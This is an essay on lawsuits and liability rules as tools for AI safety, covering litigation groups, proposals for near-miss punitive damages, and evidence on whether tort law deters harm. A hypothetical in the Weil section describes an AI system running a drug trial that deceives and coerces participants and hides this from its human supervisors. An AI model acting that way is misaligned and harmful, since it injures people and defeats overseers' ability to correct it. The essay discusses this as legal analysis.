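# Strategic litigation as an AI safety intervention and its cost-effectiveness

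## What is strategic litigation, and who uses it for AI safety?

Strategic litigation, also called impact litigation, is legal action meant to change conduct, law or policy beyond the case itself. American civil rights lawyers used it against school segregation, and climate campaigners use it today. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) cites two of the climate campaigners' successes: in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut its emissions, and in 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law partly for the sake of future generations. Since about 2023, a small number of lawyers, campaigners and donors have tried strategic litigation against AI companies. Some want redress for people already harmed by chatbots or data scraping. Others worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm so large that no company could pay for it, up to human extinction.

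A strategic suit can look exactly like an ordinary suit for compensation on paper, but the people behind it have different aims. A family that sues a chatbot company after a death may want damages and an apology. The suit becomes strategic when the family, or whoever helps to pay for it, also wants a change in the product or a ruling that other companies will have to take into account. These aims can conflict. A generous early settlement may suit the client but do nothing for the cause, and under US professional rules the client decides whether to settle. Bliss interviewed 53 people who work on law and existential risk, and spent time inside one of their organisations, a research group called the Legal Priorities Project. The interviewees foresaw that the distant benefits they hoped to win from a case might be irrelevant to the client's interests, or even opposed to them.

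### How a US civil case runs

Most of the relevant lawsuits are American. A case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, a document with the alleged facts, the laws the defendant supposedly broke and the remedy the plaintiff wants. The plaintiff also needs standing, which means an injury, suffered or about to happen, that the court can remedy. In *Juliana v. United States*, which Bliss cites, twenty-one young people sued over climate change. A federal appeals court dismissed all their claims in 2020, holding that a court could not remedy their injury. Someone who fears a disaster from a future AI model is in an even weaker position because they have no injury yet, whereas a mother whose son died after using a chatbot can at least show the court a loss.

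The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, explains this as a way to end a case before any fact-finding, on the ground that the plaintiff could not win even if every alleged fact were true. The clinic filed a brief in one such dispute, after Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If the judge had accepted that argument at the outset, the case could have ended before Garcia's lawyers saw any internal documents.

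If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. An AI company may have to hand over safety test results and staff emails about known dangers. Many defendants settle during or after this stage, often on confidential terms. A settlement pays the plaintiff but sets no precedent (a ruling that later courts must or may follow). If the parties don't settle, the case goes to trial.

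A plaintiff who wins may get money or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Courts can also grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the case is pending. AI companies seek these orders too. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI also asked for a preliminary injunction, but a federal judge refused, and xAI appealed.

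On appeal, a higher court reviews the legal reasoning, and its opinion binds the courts below it, so people who care more about the law than about the parties follow appeals closely. They can file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, without having suffered any injury themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that began work in 2024, filed one in a New York case in which people harmed by COVID-19 had sued EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, on the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. The trial judge dismissed every claim, and also wrote that laboratory accidents are rare and that scientific research carries no high degree of risk. LASST asked the appeals court to leave open whether researchers can face strict liability (liability for harm even without negligence), but did not seek to reverse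 the outcome. It worried that later judges would read the passage as a rule that researchers can never be strictly liable, however dangerous the experiment.

Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of the money recovered, and collect nothing if the client loses, but a case still has other expenses. *Litigate for impact* appealed to AI safety donors on behalf of a would-be plaintiff who had found a law firm willing to work on contingency but still had to find the money for those expenses, win or lose.

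### What a donor would want to know

A donor asked to fill such a gap will want to know the gift's cost-effectiveness, or how much good it does per dollar. This depends largely on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives a hypothetical $50,000 for an amicus brief, and the court rules as the brief urged. If the judges would have ruled that way regardless, the gift made no difference. The same is true of a gift toward a suit that the plaintiff and a contingency-fee firm would have brought anyway. To account for this, staff at the Legal Priorities Project proposed, in an internal report that Bliss quotes, weighing any legal action against the chance that legislators or officials would eventually take up the issue on their own. A donor should also consider the effect of the marginal dollar, the next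 one given, which can differ from the average effect of earlier dollars. An early grant may pay for the only brief a court receives on a question, while a later one pays for a brief that repeats what others have already argued. Some of the people Bliss interviewed were mindful that the $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable illness.

### From forum posts to organisations

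That way of thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Many of the early proposals for AI safety lawsuits also came from this movement, although it saw little value in lawyers at first. One of Bliss's interviewees described the early attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless", and law students were told they would do better to take a high-paying job and donate the money. When the Legal Priorities Project took up litigation, it looked first at engineered pandemics, where a court could act on unsafe laboratory practices. It thought AI was important but harder to influence, and turned to it once legal and political opportunities appeared.

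On the movement's online forum, one early contributor suggested a charity that would give legal help to victims of AI in cases likely to set precedents, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does for internet freedom. The contributor also hoped that enough legal risk would scare off investors and new entrants and so slow AI down. The replies were mixed, and some were well informed. Skeptics argued that confidential settlements would weaken the signal to other companies, and that courts would almost always award money and hardly ever order anyone to stop. They added that the biggest technology companies had carried on despite billion-dollar suits, so perhaps only small startups would be deterred. Still, several people thought a few early cases were worth funding, if only to learn which kinds of claim could win.

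Artists, writers and programmers were already suing AI companies without AI safety money. *Generative A.I.’s copyright problem grows* (Meyer, 2023) describes a class action filed in November 2022 over GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI, and by July 2023 OpenAI, Google and Meta also faced suits. A second forum plan, from 2023, proposed that AI safety donors support these plaintiffs. It would have started with creative workers in the European Union, whose case against scraping its author thought stronger than the American one, and then served as a template for suits over the treatment of data workers, unsafe uses of AI and pollution from computing. Manifund's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* is a similar funding request, aimed at "data piracy", misuse of models and the environmental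 harm from computing.

Readers of the plan disagreed about whether a lawsuit over one harm can do much about another. One critic pointed out that an AI running on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one running on coal, and that lost cases set bad precedents. Another feared that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic people inside the companies. A defender of the plan argued that if neighbours opposed a coal plant because it would spoil their view, a climate group would be mad not to back them. The analogy is good as long as the climate group wants the plant delayed or cancelled and the neighbours are likely to achieve that. It is weaker where the company can satisfy the plaintiff and carry on, since an AI developer can pay for its training data and still train the same model.

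Later proposals targeted AI risk more directly. On the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed changing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Judges or legislators would have to adopt this change. *Legal strategy with expert campaigning lawyers 'Foxglove'*, a plan from activists around the PauseAI campaign, proposes slowing AI developers down and attracting press coverage by partnering with Foxglove, a British nonprofit that had already fought governments and technology companies in court.

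### Who is doing it now

LASST is the clearest example of an organisation that grew out of the concern about catastrophe. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), an announcement for a talk at Harvard, describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit devoted to the safe development of AI. The team is small. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, came from the technology enforcement division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*.

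LASST is an impact-litigation group, but much of its work is not litigation. Its fundraising page lists amicus briefs, including help with one that the youth-founded AI policy group Encode filed in Musk's suit against OpenAI. LASST tracks AI and biosafety cases to find those where a brief might sway an important ruling. It also files freedom-of-information requests for government records and reads corporate filings, which is how it found that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It helped organise a coalition that lobbied state officials over OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The page lists no lawsuits of LASST's own, probably partly because of standing. A group worried about a catastrophe that has not happened has no injury to sue over, but anyone may offer a court an argument or ask an agency for its files.

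Insiders are another source of evidence. LASST runs a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers, and AIWI's *LASST*, a profile for potential applicants, describes its terms. Current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply if their legal problem is in the United States, and they do not have to prove financial need. Journalists and family members who support them can also apply, but their financial need is considered. The fund pays for advice before and after a disclosure, responses to subpoenas, defence against retaliation, and suits that the whistleblower brings. It does not pay for living costs, security, mental health care or publicity. It is unclear whether the fund is taking cases. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, lists it as inactive, while AIWI presents it as open.

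The best-known suits come from groups that act for people already harmed. Tech Justice Law, which calls itself a strategic litigation and advocacy organisation, filed Garcia's case against Character.AI, its two founders and Google in the autumn of 2024. *Ensuring AI Safety*, published by the group, describes this as the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. The group argues that conduct illegal for a human should not become legal because software carries it out, so it relies on old doctrines such as product liability and deceptive trade practices. In May 2026, together with a Yale Law School project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, it sued OpenAI on behalf of the parents of a young man who died of an overdose after consulting ChatGPT. The same week it published a framework on the remedies courts should order in such cases, which suggests that it wants changes to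 products as well as damages. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, says in *Policy in Action* that it has helped to launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and that it hopes they will set precedents for AI as a whole.

Private plaintiffs' firms can share those hopes, but they are businesses, and they need cases with enough money at stake to pay for the ones they lose. The Week's *Creatives are fighting back against AI with lawsuits* reports that Ryan Clarkson, whose firm brought class actions against Google and OpenAI, spoke of a "data rebellion" against the idea that large technology companies may take any information they like. Such suits make money when many plaintiffs have provable losses, so a firm has very little to gain from suing over a laboratory near-miss that injured nobody.

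State attorneys general don't face either problem to the same degree. As the chief law officers of the US states, they can sue companies with public money and enforce laws that private citizens cannot. Charity law has been the most important example for AI safety groups. In *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, an 80,000 Hours interview from May 2025, Whitmer explains that the directors of a nonprofit owe a legal duty to its charitable purpose, which attorneys general can enforce. The purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence is safe and benefits all of humanity. Whitmer and the other campaigners lacked the authority to enforce that duty, so they wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had it. However, attorneys general answer to the voters or officials of their own states and have plenty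 of other work, so outsiders can offer them arguments but can't decide how they use them.

Groups concerned about catastrophic AI risks and groups fighting present harms sometimes take the same side in a case. In July 2026, LASST and 28 scholars and organisations filed an amicus brief in xAI's appeal over California's training-data law. The signatories LASST names include Encode, the Secure AI Project and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with child-safety campaigners, a privacy group, Tech Justice Law and the Center for Humane Technology. Most of the brief is about ordinary consumers, such as parents who want to know what a child's chatbot was trained on and artists who want to know whether a developer used their work. But LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also argues that the court's "reasoning in this case, not merely its result" would shape what the constitution allows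 in AI governance. LASST expects direct consequences for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies building the most capable models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Those laws would be easier to challenge if the court decided that a state may not require even a summary of training data.

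## How can a lawsuit change what AI companies do?

The groups that filed the brief in xAI's appeal want to keep a law in force. Most lawsuits put pressure on a company more directly. The plaintiff can seek damages, ask a judge to order a change, negotiate one in a settlement, or obtain internal documents. A case can also change the rules for companies that weren't sued, by setting a precedent or prompting legislators to act. These routes fail for different reasons, so a suit that is unlikely to win an injunction may still uncover useful documents.

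### Deterrence

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm. Nobody has to tell the company how. This is an advantage because, as Weil told AXRP, even the leading labs don't really know how to build safe systems.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls by 1.5% of $1 billion, or $15 million, so the precaution is worth more to society than it costs. A company that always had to pay for such harms would take it. But if companies pay for only 40% of them, because some victims never learn what hurt them, some can't prove it and some never sue, the precaution saves the company only $6 million and the company skips it. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 2.5 (one divided by 0.4), which would raise the company's expected saving back to $15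 million. The economists Polinsky and Shavell recommended a rule of this kind decades ago, but courts have not adopted it.

Even with the multiplier, deterrence depends on the managers expecting to be sued and to lose, and caring about damages that may come due years later. Older industries offer some evidence on how far real companies behave this way.

The company must also be able to pay. A large developer could survive a judgment of $2.5 billion, but some of the harms that worry AI safety donors are far bigger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety regimes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The costs and risks below are Ramakrishnan's. The last two columns are calculated from them by adding the cost of each regime to the expected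 harm, with the company's loss capped at its $5 billion in assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

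The company does best with the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would save society another $1.6 billion. Multiplying the damages has no effect here, because a loss of $5 billion already takes everything the company has.

These columns assume strict liability, under which the company pays no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that had adopted the advanced regime might then persuade a jury that it was careful, and stay in business. If the advanced regime gave complete protection from liability, the company would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive regime, even for total immunity, because its expected loss with no safety measures is only $100 million. So negligence can encourage only the cheaper precautions.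 Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule gives adequate incentives against harms this large, and wants regulation that applies before the harm occurs.

### Weil's answer: damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay beforehand. When a smaller accident suggests that a developer had risked a much larger one, courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

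In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million.

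An award of $2 billion gives the developer the right incentive only if a dangerous deployment is certain to produce a near miss first. If one in ten dangerous deployments does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The award would then have to be $20 billion, but according to Weil, insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion.

The second part of the proposal is strict liability for harm from advanced AI. Weil thinks negligence is too hard to prove when nobody knows which precaution would have worked. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting, and could extend it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems. Weil considers this a modest step, but an unlikely one unless judges come to see AI as abnormally dangerous.

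Punitive damages would need a bigger change. US courts award them only for malice or recklessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, adds that there is no precedent for basing them on a harm that did not happen, and that judges could not drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone. Courts are also reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to let punitive damages far exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times as large.

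Weil therefore expects the change to come from legislatures, if it happens at all. A statute could also establish the rule before the first accident and require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that dismissed the risk would then still have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. But Weil told AXRP that plaintiffs should make the arguments in court anyway, because winning over even one state's courts would be very valuable and a refusal might prompt legislators to act. If he is right, a donor could reasonably fund an argument that will probably lose.

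Some legislators have taken up strict liability. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes a New York bill that would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using them. The bill was in committee in January 2026. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill for US states. Developers of the largest general-purpose models would be strictly liable once a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. The key provisions do not include damages for near misses or compulsory insurance. Weil's clinical trial, with 100 victims and $10 million of harm, would fall below the model bill's thresholds for death, injury and property damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $200 billion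 disaster would bankrupt the developer before most victims received any money.

#### Objections to the proposal

Near misses may never happen, because a very capable system might behave well until it could do enormous damage, or because developers might fix small, embarrassing failures and leave the large danger in place. Weil concedes both points and offers a partial remedy, which is to tie punitive damages to how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This would stop courts from awarding punitive damages for accidents unrelated to the large risk, but it would do nothing about a danger that gives no warning.

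It is also unclear how a jury would arrive at a figure like 0.2%. If an expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, that estimate would justify $1 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, and that a regulator would have to make the same estimate earlier, with less evidence. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't show that juries would be right on average. A developer who expects juries to underestimate the risk will take too much of it.

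Ramakrishnan objects mainly to strict liability, arguing that a developer that pays for every misuse of its model, but collects only a small part of the benefit to others, will hold back useful abilities. For example, the same skill at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Weil would have developers pay for the harm and the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave a developer just as keen to block the particular ability that might get it sued.

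They also disagree about what negligence law covers. Weil argues that a court would not ask whether a company should have built a model at all, just as a court in a driving case asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan points to a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Releasing a model known to be dangerous could be negligent in the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers had argued that they took reasonable precautions, the usual defence to a negligence claim.

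Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on this point, but it weakens Weil's proposal less than it first appears to, because near-miss damages don't depend on strict liability. A legislature could allow them in ordinary negligence cases, and courts could still impose them while the company had money to pay.

Some harms fall outside both versions. For example, if one company releases a model's weights, a foreign competitor learns from them, and a third company rushes out an unsafe system in response, Weil doubts that any court would hold the first company responsible for the resulting harm.

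### Court orders and settlements

An injunction doesn't depend on the company's finances, because the judge orders the change directly. But the plaintiff must have standing and persuade the judge that money would not be an adequate remedy. The order must also be specific enough for someone to check compliance. A judge can order a chatbot company to verify users' ages or end conversations about suicide, but an order that makes a frontier model safe is much harder to write. Weil argues that no regulator could write such rules today, short of banning models beyond a certain capability, and a judge with only two parties and a trial record to draw on is in no better position. Injunctions therefore suit known faults in existing products better than the dangers of future ones.

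A settlement can include terms that a court would hesitate to order, such as an outside audit or a change to how a company tests its models. The plaintiff must be willing to use bargaining power on terms that benefit strangers, and the company must fear the trial enough to accept them. Afterwards, somebody needs the right and the means to check that the company complies. The plaintiff's bargaining power also depends on the law. Ramakrishnan observes that a heavy burden of proof lowers the amount a victim can expect in a settlement, and proposes letting juries infer negligence from a model's outrageous behavior alone, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

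### Facts from discovery

Internal documents revealed in a lawsuit can hurt a company even if the plaintiff receives no money. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the penalties do. Negligence suits are especially useful for this because the plaintiff has to investigate what the company did wrong. Strict liability gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate, though lawyers would still look for misconduct because it can bring punitive damages.

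In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, discovery might settle a dispute about safety testing. His estate alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Test schedules and emails could show who is right. When Ramakrishnan described the case, these were claims in court filings, so the lawyers had made them without a full discovery record.

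Discovery can inform people outside the case only if the suit survives the motion to dismiss and lasts until the company hands over its files. The documents must then become public, which a confidentiality order or an early settlement can prevent. Someone also has to explain them. Ramakrishnan warns that many independent experts used to work at the leading developers and may still own their stock, while outside testing groups rely on the same companies for access to models. A donor could help by paying for experts without those ties. One drawback of this route is that the threat of discovery can discourage a company from looking for dangers.

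### Precedent, and which cases to bring

A ruling can raise the standard of care for companies that were not party to the case. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 decision about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though tugs commonly went without radios, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry some legal force. A plaintiff could use them to show what a reasonable developer would have done. Weil takes a similar but more cautious view, that ignoring such guidelines would be evidence of negligence but not proof of it.

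A case sets a binding precedent only if it reaches an appeals court without settling and the judges decide the question the litigator cares about. The facts of the case matter too, because later courts will compare their own cases with them. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a litigator should choose cases with this in mind.

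In the model, each case is a point whose position represents its facts. A high court decides every case by a fixed rule, *f\**. Lower courts see only the high court's past decisions and learn a rule, *f*, that fits all of them. The litigator wants the lower courts to follow a third rule, *g*. The litigator can choose which cases the high court hears, but not how it decides them, and tries to choose cases that make *f* and *g* disagree as rarely as possible about future cases.

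Dutz and colleagues study two versions. In the simpler one, a single number captures the facts of a case, and lower courts copy the decision in the most similar precedent. Suppose the number measures how much care a company took, from 0 to 100, with future cases spread evenly along the scale. The high court would let victims win when the score is below 20. A safety group wants the line at 40, with companies above it winning, so that they have a reason to be careful. There are no precedents yet, and lower courts let every victim win. The group brings a case at 19, which it wins, and another at 61, which it loses. Lower courts now draw the line halfway between the two, at 40, which is twice the high court's own threshold. The group needed the loss because, with the win as the only precedent, lower courts would still let every victim win.

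However, the group has to lose the right case. Any loss brings an immediate improvement, because lower courts would stop ruling for every victim, which the group thinks is right in only 40% of cases, and start ruling for every company, which it thinks is right in 60%. A group that planned only one case ahead might therefore bring a case at 45. After that loss, even a win at 19 puts the line at 32, and no later case can raise it to 40. Dutz and colleagues found other situations in which each case alone makes things worse, but several together would achieve the goal exactly. They also give an algorithm for picking the best set from a list of available cases.

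Losing on purpose is useful in this example because the group wants careful companies to win. In the one-number version, a group that only wanted victims to win more often would gain nothing from losing, since each loss can only widen the range of cases that companies win.

The second version allows any number of relevant facts, *d*. Lower courts separate wins from losses with a flat boundary (a straight line when there are two facts) and place it as far as possible from the nearest precedents on either side. Computer scientists call this method a support vector machine. If the litigator can bring any imaginable case, two cases are enough to produce any achievable boundary. One must be a win and the other a loss, at equal distances on either side of the desired boundary and closer together than any other win and loss.

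Whether a boundary is achievable depends on the high court's own boundary and on existing precedents. If the two boundaries cross, the directions in which they favour plaintiffs must differ by less than 90 degrees, and no precedent may lie on the desired boundary or in the region where the two give different outcomes. If they are parallel, they must favour plaintiffs in the same direction, and no precedent may lie closer to the desired boundary than the high court's boundary does. One early ruling in the region where the outcomes differ can therefore make the desired boundary unachievable, which gives some support to the forum critic who feared bad precedents from lost cases.

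Dutz and colleagues also model a high court that can discard old precedents it no longer agrees with, but only when a new ruling can't be reconciled with them. The litigator may then need up to 2*d* + 1 cases, or 21 if ten facts matter.

Real litigators have much less control than the one in the model, who knows exactly how the high court will rule and is the only one bringing cases. The model's high court also gives no reasons for its decisions, whereas real judges write opinions that can matter more than the result. Dutz and colleagues caution that we may learn nothing about actual US courts from so simple a model. The assumption of a single litigator is especially unrealistic for AI. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen suits against AI developers, seven of them filed against OpenAI on the same day in November 2025. A donor who carefully chose two cases could find that another lawyer had already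 taken a worse one to the appeals court. The advice to plan several cases ahead is sound, but a small organisation may be better placed to follow it by writing amicus briefs in other people's appeals.

### Legislators, and the laws they have already passed

A lawsuit gives legislators a named victim and a set of specific accusations. Ramakrishnan reports that recent AI liability bills mostly respond to the kinds of harm alleged in the chatbot cases, such as suicides. California passed a law in 2025 that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and another that stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Michigan and Florida legislators also proposed chatbot bills. It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused, since the deaths were newsworthy in themselves. Some of the laws cover only the kinds of harm alleged in the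 cases. A rule about companion chatbots does little to stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, but the rule against blaming the AI could matter in a suit over any kind of harm.

Legislators can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by reducing it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports on an Illinois bill to limit suits over events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. If it passed, a developer that met these conditions could escape liability for a disaster it caused through ordinary carelessness.

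When a company challenges a safety law in court, as xAI did in California, the litigator's job is to defend the existing law. The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. These duties apply before anyone is hurt, so they can influence how a company handles the risk of a disaster it could never pay for, which is hard to do through damages.

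Defending a law in court only helps if the law makes AI safer. A developer can comply with a disclosure rule and still take large risks, as long as it describes them. The state's lawyers will usually defend the law anyway, so an outside group has to offer an argument that they would have missed or made less well. The defence matters most when the challenge is constitutional, because legislators can rewrite a statute that a court has misread, but they can't overrule a decision that the First Amendment forbids this kind of disclosure.

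## Has the threat of being sued made other industries safer?

Lawmakers have repeatedly changed how much careless doctors and companies must pay, so researchers can test whether the threat of damages makes people careful. If it does, harm should rise when a new law weakens the threat. Van Rooij and Brownlee call the evidence inconclusive in *Does Tort Deter?*, and the research on car accidents is typical. Some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault compensation, while others found no such effect from no-fault laws in American states. Both findings could be right, since the American laws restricted lawsuits less.

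### Doctors

Many US states have capped the damages that injured patients can receive for pain and suffering. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) compared changes in states that adopted caps with changes in states that did not, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. The caps made hardly any difference to avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening, injuries to mothers in childbirth, or hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes. The study's margin of error allows for at most 2% fewer of these deaths in states without a cap.

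Frakes and Jena think this is because malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other doctors customarily do. A doctor who follows custom has little to fear, with or without a cap. So they also looked at states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard. Care improved substantially where the national standard was higher and did not get worse where it was lower. In the version they published in 2016, Frakes and Jena are more tentative, writing only that quality "may improve". Their method also compares states that changed their laws at different times, which can mislead if the effect varies between states or grows over the years.

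If the finding is right, a ruling that raises the standard of care could improve safety more than a large award would. An AI litigator would want a ruling like the tugboat decision, which faulted a company for lacking a radio that most tugs also lacked. But the national medical standard described care that doctors elsewhere already knew how to give, whereas AI developers have no equivalent set of known precautions for the most dangerous abilities of future models.

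*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) did find harm from damage caps. An earlier version, which the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Preventable injuries in hospital rose by 10% to 15% in the five states. Deaths did not rise, and the injuries increased gradually, so studies that counted deaths or stopped soon after the reform could have missed the effect. The main weaknesses are that the injury counts came from billing records, which omit many injuries, and that something other than the caps may have caused the rise.

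It is somewhat surprising that caps had any effect, because doctors bear so little of the cost of their errors. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that insurance pays most awards, and that premiums rarely depend on a doctor's own record. An AI company sued in its own name would probably bear more of the cost.

Zabinski and Black are in the minority. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps generally do not make patients worse off. One study they cover examined military doctors, whom active-duty patients cannot sue, and found that this immunity had no detectable effect on births. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study can also find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise. A hospital association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit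 from caps.

All of this research depends on large numbers of similar injuries. If chatbots harm enough people in similar ways, researchers could one day compare states with strict chatbot laws to states with lenient ones. They could not do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Cars, planes and vaccines

Doctors are individuals, whereas AI developers are companies that sell a product. Polinsky and Shavell, the economists who recommended multiplying damages, are much less enthusiastic about product liability as it exists. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that customers and regulators already push companies to make widely sold products safe, so lawsuits add little. They also report that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar an injured customer receives.

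Their evidence comes from three industries in which litigation grew rapidly:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accidents had been falling for years, and they fell more slowly after liability expanded. This comparison can't rule out that the easy safety improvements had already been made.
- **Cars.** A statistical study of 1950 to 1988 found no effect of liability on road deaths. Total deaths are a crude measure, since most crashes have nothing to do with a defect in the car.
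- **The diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine.** Suits rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine became no safer. But manufacturers may have had no safer version to switch to.

Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. One study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that liability reduced sales of new planes, so people kept flying older, riskier ones. More generally, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) describe in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* how lower liability costs could prevent accidents by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper.

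Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a handful of weak studies don't justify abandoning a whole body of law. They consider planes and vaccines unusual products, and cite interviews in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did. The same executives found it hard to tell what the law required. Goldberg and Zipursky add that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce one another, so market pressure and regulation might weaken if the lawsuits stopped.

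Both sides cite John Graham's research on cars. Graham also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could rupture and catch fire in a crash. He concluded that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, but that it contributed to most of them and sometimes brought them sooner. For a donor to AI safety, bringing a precaution forward by two years could be very valuable if models become much more capable in that time.

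In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reply that their critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. They also deny wanting to abolish it for all widely sold products. The evidence favors their position, but their own reasoning makes the case for liability stronger in AI. They consider that case stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by buying elsewhere. Most victims of an AI disaster would be strangers in this sense. AI developers also face much less safety regulation than aircraft or vaccine makers, which leaves more risk for liability to reduce.

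### Medical implants

Liability can also make companies abandon a product. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant business, even when the devices had nothing wrong with them.

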